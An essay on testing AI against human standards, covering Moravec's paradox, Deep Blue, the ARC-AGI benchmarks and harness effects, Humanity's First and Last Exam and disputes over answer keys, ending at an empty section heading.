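# Human-centred tests of machine intelligence: what it means to judge AI by what people find easy, hard or nuanced

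## How people enter a test of machine intelligence

Researchers usually find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by testing it, and most of these tests take at least one thing from people: the choice of tasks, the scale that ranks tasks by difficulty, or the result that counts as success. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that people have given machines IQ tests and similar tests since the very beginning of AI.

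Researchers now usually test and compare AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of two thousand exam questions and an answer key, with the share of right answers as the score. That score measures performance on those questions only, but the makers also give the benchmark a name, such as "reading comprehension", and claims then tend to go beyond the evidence. When the journal *Nature* ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, Mitchell replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that the claim rested on particular benchmarks and their labels. Psychologists call the property behind such a label a construct, meaning something a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reading comprehension or intelligence.

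### Chess as a worked example

A human anchor is any point at which a test depends on people. A test can depend on them for its choice of tasks, its scale of difficulty or its pass mark, and computer chess depends on them for all three.

Early AI researchers chose to work on chess because they thought it was one of the hardest things people do and part of what makes people unique, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They could have started with recognising faces or folding shirts.

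Choosing tasks also means leaving some out. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, observes that people call a problem easy when it comes naturally to them and hard when it takes talent and effort, and that they mostly overlook problems no person can solve. There is no reason to include such problems in an intelligence test made for people, but machines can solve some of them. For example, software has predicted a person's age, sex and smoking status from an image of the retina. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* notes that many large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about the text with reasonable accuracy.

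The chess scale is human too. Players carry a rating, a number that rises when they beat other rated players and falls when they lose, so it has meaning only against the pool of players who produced it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, charted forty years of chess programs on this scale in *Power and Presence* (1998). The line starts in 1956 at 800, which he labels "infant", and reaches more than 2700, "world champion", in 1997. (No infant plays chess, of course. The label is there to make the number vivid.)

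The essay *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* points out that people differ so much at any given task that "human performance" has no single value. In chess, the public took the world champion as the pass mark. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997, the year people remember. A lower pass mark would have given an earlier date. According to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon were already playing at grandmaster level, among the hundred best players in the world. If the pass mark had been beating a casual player, the date would have been earlier still.

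A test can depend on people at one of these points but not at another. For example, a test of calculating π can be scored by the number of correct digits, a scale that does not depend on people. William Shanks, working by hand for several years, had reached 707 digits by 1873, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion. People enter this test only because someone chose π as worth calculating and because someone might use Shanks's result as the mark to beat.

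### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists were among the first to find that the tasks that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for machines. If they were, human anchors would do little harm, because a machine that managed the hard tasks could presumably manage the easy ones too, and a tester could use the human scale to measure its level.

Moravec describes the early results in robotics as a shock. By 1965, researchers had programs that could prove theorems in geometry and logic, solve calculus problems and play checkers competently. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that programs could collect information directly from the world. The pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs performed well below the level of a six-month-old child, taking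 hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failing completely. The gap remained in 1991, when a computer could play grandmaster chess if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that arithmetic and chess were easier to automate than walking and seeing. Its best-known statement is in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage that Narayanan quotes. He calls it "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance out of computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. In an essay from the 1970s, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he had already listed seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, the things people do most naturally, as the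 most difficult to automate.

His explanation starts from evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, the survival of humans and their ancestors depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. People overlook their skill at seeing because every other person and nearly every animal has it too, but they notice chess because few people play it well.

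Computers do arithmetic with as few switching operations as possible, whereas a person doing a sum by hand uses billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, imagines a surgeon rewiring a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. The rewired brain would calculate a million times faster than the early computers. People's poor performance at sums therefore reflects how the brain is organised, and is little guide to how much computation sums require.

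Moravec made rough estimates of how computers compare with people at different tasks. He compared the retina's edge-detecting and motion-detecting circuits with computer vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that a computer would need a billion computations a second to match one retina. He then scaled this up to the whole brain. By his 1991 figures, the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. These numbers are shaky. His estimate for the whole brain rose from ten trillion operations a second in 1991 to 100 trillion instructions a second by 1998, and he called the step from retina to brain a risky extrapolation. But for testing, the order of the tasks matters more than the exact figures, and it would stay the same even if the estimates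 were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes a "landscape of human competence" in which height represents difficulty for a machine. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. He compares computer power to a flood that began to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by the time he wrote. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. People perform the tasks on the peaks without effort, but few get far with those in the foothills.

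Narayanan says nobody has checked whether tasks that are easy for people are generally hard for machines, and vice versa. A proper check would take a sample of all tasks, rate each for difficulty to people and to AI, and plot one rating against the other. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they talk about soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and searching the web, which is the reverse. Leaving out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both makes this pattern look like a general rule. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation for it, since reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could have without common sense. He thinks it matters more whether a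 task is closed, with fully specified rules as in chess, or open-ended, as in law or scientific research.

The objection weakens the paradox as a way to forecast progress in AI. Machine vision was a standard example of a hard problem until around 2012, when deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) brought a sudden jump in object recognition that the paradox did not predict. But the objection does not weaken the point about testing, and may even strengthen it. If researchers are drawn to the tasks on which people and machines differ, those tasks are likely to end up in benchmarks, and they are the ones where difficulty for people is the least reliable guide to difficulty for machines.

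### What became of chess

Kasparov said he saw signs of mind in Deep Blue, and spoke of an "alien intelligence". The engineers who built it made no such claim, and their view prevailed. They had given it a large store of openings and endings, scoring rules tuned with grandmasters' help, and enough speed to look ahead fourteen half-moves on average. Deni Ellis Béchard writes in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) that chess had been a proxy for thinking, but suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence after 1997. He cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets their definition, and then regard the skill it has mastered as mechanical.

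Computer arithmetic had also stopped impressing people decades earlier. Those who saw the first electronic computers thought of them as "giant brains" because they did something that no animal can do and that takes a person years of training. Moravec argues that the awe wore off because the machines turned out to be stupid at everything else, and because people do sums so laboriously that they can see every small mechanical step. Good chess players cannot watch their own thinking in that way, so they describe it with words like strategy and understanding.

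Hofstadter attributes the demotion of chess to vanity, and he is probably partly right, but there was also a decent reason for it. In people, skill at chess comes with many other abilities, such as holding a conversation and finding the way home. Deep Blue could only play chess. The inference from good chess to general ability depended on the player being human, which hardly anyone had needed to spell out before a machine won. The revision still looks bad because of its timing, since no machine can ever pass if people correct a standard only after a machine has met it.

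Some researchers responded by asking for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad ability across many kinds of task. The term caught on among people who thought that projects like Deep Blue had narrowed the field, as Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). People still disagree about how broad the ability must be and whom the AI should be compared with.

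### Three questions that people run together

Kasparov and the engineers were partly answering different questions. One can ask whether a system can do what people do, whether it is like a person, or whether it is intelligent. Deep Blue could play chess as well as the best human player, but it was not like him, since it examined 200 million positions a second and its designers never meant it to think as people do. Whether it was intelligent depends on what the word means, and Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, told Axios in *AI's flawed human yardstick* that intelligence has no widely accepted definition and therefore no general test.

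Yampolskiy gives an example in which a machine resembles a person but performs some tasks badly. A company announces a human-level AI and lets you try it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that its AI can't do these things because most people can't. The machine is worse at multiplication than a pocket calculator because it is so like a person. The calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but it is useless for higher mathematics and isn't like a person in any respect.

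People arguing about AI in public constantly switch between the questions. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted an AI "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025, while Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in the same week that human-level AI was far off. Axios presented these as conflicting timelines, but they conflict only if "smarter" and "human-level" refer to the same thing. A few researchers keep the questions separate. When Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale of AGI in 2023, they said explicitly that they were grading what a system can do, not how it does it.

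### Two opposite errors

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish two opposite errors in comparing machines with people. Anthropomorphic bias is crediting a non-human system with human qualities without sufficient evidence. Anthropocentric bias is judging a non-human system by human standards without a reason for applying them, and it includes refusing to recognise real competence that differs from our own.

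A law exam can lead to both anthropomorphic and anthropocentric errors. Suppose a language model passes, and the examiner concludes that it could practise law, as a person with that score might. Mitchell warns against this step, because a machine's score on a human exam is not as reliable a guide to what it can do outside the exam. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, go further and count evaluating language models on benchmarks made for humans as an anthropomorphic assumption in itself. Now suppose the model fails, and the examiner concludes that it knows no law, because a person who failed so badly would know none. This is the anthropocentric error, and it also comes from reading a machine's result as if it were a person's.

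The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related mistake, judging non-humans against an inflated picture of human abilities. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar tests, where a critic may demand near-perfect scores from a neural network but excuse the errors that people make.

A human standard is not biased in itself. An employer who wants to know whether a program can take over a clerk's work has good reason to compare it with the clerk. The definition of bias depends on whether there is a reason for the comparison, and so do two criticisms of human-centred testing.

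The first criticism is that researchers judge intelligence by tasks that stand out to people, without first defining intelligence. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes a version of this criticism, arguing that neither theory nor evidence sufficiently justifies reading benchmark scores as measurements of human-like traits such as intelligence.

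The second criticism is that definitions centred on humans exclude some humans. The title of one essay, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, expresses the view that most people should be able to meet a standard meant to describe human general intelligence.

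## Tests built from what people find easy

Few people could beat a world chess champion, as Deep Blue did. Some researchers now build tests from tasks that almost anyone can do without training. Suppose someone solves an unfamiliar puzzle in half a minute, while a language model that has passed a law exam gets it wrong. The person had not studied the puzzle beforehand, and the model was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the person's success can hardly be due to having studied more. The person seems to have some ability that the model lacks.

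This argument treats a failure as evidence that an ability is not general. It therefore avoids the mistake people made about chess, which was to take success at one hard task as a sign of general ability. But it assumes that the person and the model faced the same task under comparable conditions, and that the failure was not a fluke.

### Grid puzzles and core knowledge

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the best-known test of this kind in 2019, along with a theory that defines intelligence as how efficiently one acquires skills. His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape or to slide each block until it hits a wall. The ARC Prize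 Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now maintains the series, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

The puzzles are meant to be impossible to solve from memory. Each has its own rule, so a system cannot look up the answer, and a handful of examples is too few for statistical learning that needs huge amounts of data. To avoid failures caused by missing knowledge, the puzzles draw only on "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for basic notions that people are supposed to share whatever their schooling or culture, such as that an object holds together as it moves, or that one shape can be inside another.

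The designers also look for tasks that are hard for AI. They say the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. They define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. As AI systems close the gap on one version, ARC Prize builds another around what they still cannot do. It announces these revisions in advance, which is more honest than downgrading chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue had won. But a low score on a new version is still partly a result of the designers choosing tasks that AI systems do badly.

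The first version remained hard for AI for about five years. In 2020 the winner of a public contest solved roughly 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next few years, but they did poorly on the puzzles without time to reason, and this was still true of the newest models in March 2026. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5%, using a model that kept training during the test. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, became the first general-purpose systems to make real progress.

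ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that combine several steps. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as the earlier version's puzzles took, so these were "easy" only in a relative sense. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. Contest entries run under tight computing limits, so 24% was not the limit for AI in general. The foundation credits large reasoning models with clear progress on ARC-AGI-2.

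The foundation suspects, though, that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model received grids as rows of integers, with no explanation of which integer stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the code that ARC puzzles use. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it does not show how much that knowledge raised the score.

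### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. The player has to explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess the unstated goal and plan how to reach it. Quick reflexes don't help, because the game waits for each move. The designers again limit the games to core knowledge, which includes objects, simple geometry, gravity and bouncing, and things that seem to pursue a goal. They allow no letters or numbers, no pictures of keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go".

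They kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it, which is a generous standard for "easy". They also ran programs that pressed keys at random, and aimed to reject any level that such a program could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The opening levels were an exception because they serve as tutorials, and players sometimes get through them by luck.

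The score depends on how many actions a system takes to finish each level, compared with a fairly good human player who is also seeing the game for the first time. If the human needs *h* actions and the system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small allowance for beating the human. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 therefore scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

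Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as the human player and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the human on each of those three levels, it scores 10%.

The foundation chose to count actions because this gives people and machines a common unit and penalises a system that tries everything until something works. But the reported results for people and models use different scales, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the launch. The foundation's statement that humans solve 100% of the games means that every game was finished by at least some people, whereas the models' percentages are squared efficiencies.

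At launch the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Squaring cannot be the main reason for such a low score, because a model that finished only the tutorial of every five-level game, with twice as many actions as the human player, would still have scored about 1.7%. The models mostly failed to make any progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's next model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

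Scores then rose sharply, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 30.2% in July. On 3 September, about six months after the launch, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports ARC Prize's caution that the games are closed environments and that a near-perfect score on them does not prove AGI.

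### One model, two scores

Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same hidden games with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. It sends the model a new request for each of the many moves in a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of connecting these requests. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

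Suppose Astra works out on its twelfth move that blue blocks can be pushed. The Provider Adapter keeps its reasoning available on the thirteenth move. With the Standard harness, Astra has to work this out again unless it wrote it down.

ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
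|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The two headline figures are the best result for each harness, so they compare maximum effort with high effort. At the same setting, the gap is usually wider, about 45 points at high effort and 60 at medium. Extra thinking raised the Standard score a great deal but made almost no difference under the Provider Adapter, probably because Astra spent much of the extra thinking under the Standard harness on recovering what it had lost between moves. The costs are consistent with this explanation, since at medium effort the Standard run cost about $48,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $19,000.

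OpenAI had already complained about the test conditions in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% overall on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% with the new settings. These scores are probably not comparable, because the gain would be nearly fivefold and OpenAI claimed only a threefold one. The higher score may well come from the public games, which are easier.

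Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize originally said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, because a truly general system should not need outside help. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness.

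I think Chollet's line is roughly right, and it counts against The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Retained reasoning contains no solutions. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features but still performed far worse than Astra, so the harness alone cannot explain Astra's ability.

The foundation likened its original rule to testing a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no tools. But that person would remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move is tested under different conditions.

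In an earlier experiment, researchers at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 around a few public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that neither perception nor the format of the requests was holding models back, and that hand-made strategies do not carry over to new games. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could perceive the grid well enough to win the first game. It is weaker evidence about the format, because the harness supplied memory as well as strategy by letting the model run code to search its own past moves. Astra's two scores suggest that memory matters a lot.

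The 99.9% shows that Astra could learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, though anyone who had seen only the 62.7% might have concluded otherwise. Lost reasoning was an auxiliary factor, which is something other than the ability being tested that makes a test taker fail. So a failure on an easy task shows only that the model and its harness together could not do it under those conditions. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, a tester has to change the conditions and see whether the failure persists.

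Astra scored 62.7% even on the Standard harness, far above any score at launch, so the models themselves had improved too, and the harness does not explain all the early failures. The 99.9% score is also open to question. Keeping the games private stops a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train on large numbers of similar games, which the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles.

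### Humanity's First Exam

A single wrong answer may also be a fluke, because language models do not always give the same answer to the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), published by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, measures this inconsistency. Its benchmark has 544 prompts, some with images, in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

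The team first collected social-media posts in which people showed off elementary mistakes by new models. They sorted the mistakes into narrow skills, such as counting objects or obeying a formatting instruction, and wrote new "seed" prompts for each skill. A seed had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise. It also needed "shock value", meaning that it would look absurd for a leading model to fail it. Finally, at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

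The researchers then tested 18 models, and the five best gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single attempts. On a lenient measure, where failures don't count if a retry succeeds, all five scored 100%. On the strict measure, which requires consistent success across a whole family, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

Requiring several answers to all be right is bound to lower a model's score. If a model answers each prompt correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four prompts right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. That is close to the observed average, so the strict measure may simply take one answer to each of the four prompts.

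The lowest score rules this out. A model that is right 96% of the time makes four errors per hundred answers. Even if each error fell in a different family of four answers, only 16% of families would contain an error, so the model would score at least 84%. One of the top five scored 80.5%, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. Repeated attempts must therefore count as well, which matches Kelly and colleagues' description of a test of consistency across both repeated runs and related prompts.

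If each of the four prompts must be answered correctly on four runs, a family needs sixteen correct answers. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would manage that about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. They also scored 100% on the lenient measure, so the exam finds few abilities that they lack entirely, and their failures are mostly on tasks that they can do on some attempts but not others.

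The exam's percentages overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only seeds that some model had already failed.

### Human eyes and human conventions

Choosing tasks that people pass and models fail also selects for whatever the two do most differently, and vision is a large part of that. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers involve visual perception, and extra reasoning helps much less with these errors than with those involving text and symbols. The 73% figure is only a rough guide to where models are weakest, because it also depends on how many prompts use pictures. Narayanan suspected that the same selection effect was behind Moravec's paradox.

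The objection also concerns how people choose the questions. People divide a scene into objects, separate the front from the back, and notice some details while ignoring others, and they write questions about what they notice. Software can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina and people cannot, so nobody would put that question in an exam of easy tasks. A test of this kind can therefore penalise a system for missing what people see, but it gives no credit for detecting anything else.

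*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark from Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian, has 522 questions about pictures and video clips that people answer by intuition. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that people scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra had beaten most human testers at unfamiliar games. The benchmark's makers analysed more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% of them to errors in vision and 5% to errors in logic.

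Some of the questions are about whether a car will fit through a gap between parked cars, and others are about who in a room holds unspoken power. Whether the car fits doesn't depend on how the observer sees. Who holds power is harder to settle without relying on how people read posture and glances, which varies with custom. A model that gets the second kind of question wrong may only be unfamiliar with the custom.

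The objection therefore has less force against Humanity's First Exam than it might seem. Four of the mugs have no steam, and a model that says five is wrong about the picture. But the objection does change how the result should be interpreted. If most of the errors are visual, the exam shows that leading models perceive images unreliably, and the result shouldn't be taken as evidence of poor reasoning.

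ARC-AGI's designers tried to remove conventions from the start, but they could not remove perception altogether. A person looking at a coloured picture notices a symmetrical shape at once, whereas Gemini 3 received rows of integers and had to work out the symmetry. Even "objectness", the most basic item of core knowledge, describes how people group what they see. People may find the games easy because of how they see, but a system can win without seeing that way. Opus 4.6 won a game once it had the right harness, and Astra won nearly all of them. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

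### Why reliability on easy tasks matters

In practice, someone who hands work to an AI system needs it to get the simple parts right, whether or not those parts reveal anything about intelligence. Kelly and colleagues argue that inconsistent results leave people unsure where a model is worth using, and that people can't use a model for many automated or critical tasks until they can trust it to complete them every time.

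The need for reliability is greatest when an autonomous agent carries out many steps with nobody checking. If every step has to succeed and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes twenty steps only about 54% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes them about 98% of the time. Real agents may do better than this, since they can sometimes notice a mistake and try again. Humanity's First Exam does not measure this ability, because it uses only single questions so that the results reflect the model and not its tools or harness.

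This reply gives a reason for using the human standard, and that reason separates a fair comparison from anthropocentric bias. People build their workflows around what they expect any competent helper to manage, and a helper that fails there causes trouble however well it does at mathematics. The reply justifies the strict scoring rule better than the choice of questions. A test of fitness for work would draw its easy tasks from the work itself, in proportion to how often they come up and how much damage a mistake would do. Choosing questions for shock value is a poor substitute, because absurd mistakes can be harmless and damaging ones are often too dull for anyone to post.

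## Tests built from what people find hard or slow

Tests made of easy tasks can show that a system is unreliable, but only tasks from experts can show whether it can do work that few people can. A system that translates an ancient inscription or finds the bug in a molecular simulation has done something useful, whether or not it worked the way a person would. Measuring tasks by how long they take people also makes results easier to understand. A score of 40% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have a fair idea of what five hours of skilled work is.

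### Humanity's Last Exam

By the start of 2025, leading models had nearly perfect scores on many academic benchmarks, as *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) pointed out, so those scores no longer revealed much about further progress. The benchmark of the same name was an attempt to fix this with much harder questions. (Humanity's First Exam, the test with the coffee mugs, presumably owes its name to this one.)

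The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gathered questions from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, *Nature*, 2026). They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Each answer had to be short, easy to check and hard to find with a quick web search. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew are closed, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation.

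The organisers put each question to several leading models before any reviewer saw it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to 6,000, and the organisers published 2,500 and kept others private.

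The first scores were very low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. But the organisers had used these same four models to screen the questions, and had rejected any exact-answer question that one of them got right. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would therefore have scored zero on the remaining exact-answer questions, however much it knew. The four models scored above zero mainly because their answers vary between attempts. The *Nature* paper says the low scores are "partially by design".

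The filter doesn't fully explain the low scores, because DeepSeek R1 was not one of the models used for filtering and still scored only 8.5% on the questions without images. However, models with similar training may well share the same gaps.

The organisers also compare the models with "the expert human frontier", which no individual could reach because the questions cover more than a hundred subjects. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) accurately describes the exam as a probe of what today's AI cannot do. But in an article from Texas A&M University (2026), a contributor calls it one of the clearest assessments of "the gap between AI and human intelligence". The exam can't measure the size of that gap because it leaves out most of what models get right.

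Later models scored much higher, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 21.6% and GPT-5 reaching 25.3%. In early 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues) reported 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the text-only questions. The best score had risen about fivefold in roughly a year. This probably overstates the improvement, because the filter had lowered the starting scores and the developers of later models had access to the published questions.

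### The dispute over wrong answers

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, questioned the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam after checking its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and a group of experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

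The filter can turn a small rate of errors like these among submissions into a large one in the exam. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question looks hard enough to keep. As an invented example, suppose 5% of 1,000 submissions have a wrong official answer, and models fail on 14% of the others. All 50 faulty questions pass the filter, along with 133 sound ones, so 27% of the surviving questions are faulty. Later reviewers would have to catch the errors, and the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution.

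The organisers put the disagreement among experts at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The rate for those three subjects rises to 25% if one reviewer's dissent counts as disagreement. The organisers argue that one reviewer isn't enough, because sometimes only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper that settled a question. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and don't appear in the literature. That explains why published work might not support an answer better than it explains why published work would contradict one.

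Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, went through all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the official answers were wrong, because some revisions corrected only the worked explanation, which has no effect on scores. They then tested models on the exam before and after the corrections:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
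|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

The last two columns cover only questions where the auditors changed the question or its official answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on these questions and 10 points on the whole exam, so they must make up about 26% of the exam. The other two models' results give the same share.

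Once corrected, these questions were slightly easier for the models than the rest of the exam. Many may have passed the filter because their original answers were wrong, not because they were hard. Another possible explanation is that Zhai and colleagues used models to help find errors and check repairs, which may have biased the corrected answers towards those models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but Alibaba also develops models, so an independent audit would be useful.

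### What a pass predicts

A high score would be hard to interpret even if the answer key were perfect. The bar exam, which people in many places must pass to practise law, raises the same problem as chess did with Deep Blue. A person who passes has usually learned other skills too, such as noticing when a client has left out an important fact. A language model can learn to answer the questions from a vast amount of legal text, including old exams, without learning the rest of the job. A pass may therefore be much weaker evidence of legal competence in a model than in a person.

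This argument shows only that the inference needs separate evidence for models, not that it fails. A researcher could give several models both the exam and a sample of real legal work, and check whether the models with higher exam scores do the work better. If they do, the exam is a fair way to rank models. That wouldn't show that a model at the human pass mark is as good as a lawyer with the same score. That conclusion would require something close to what psychologists call measurement invariance.

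Unlike the bar exam, Humanity's Last Exam has never been required for a job, so there is no record of what scores on it predict, even for people. Its organisers say that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own.

### METR's time horizon

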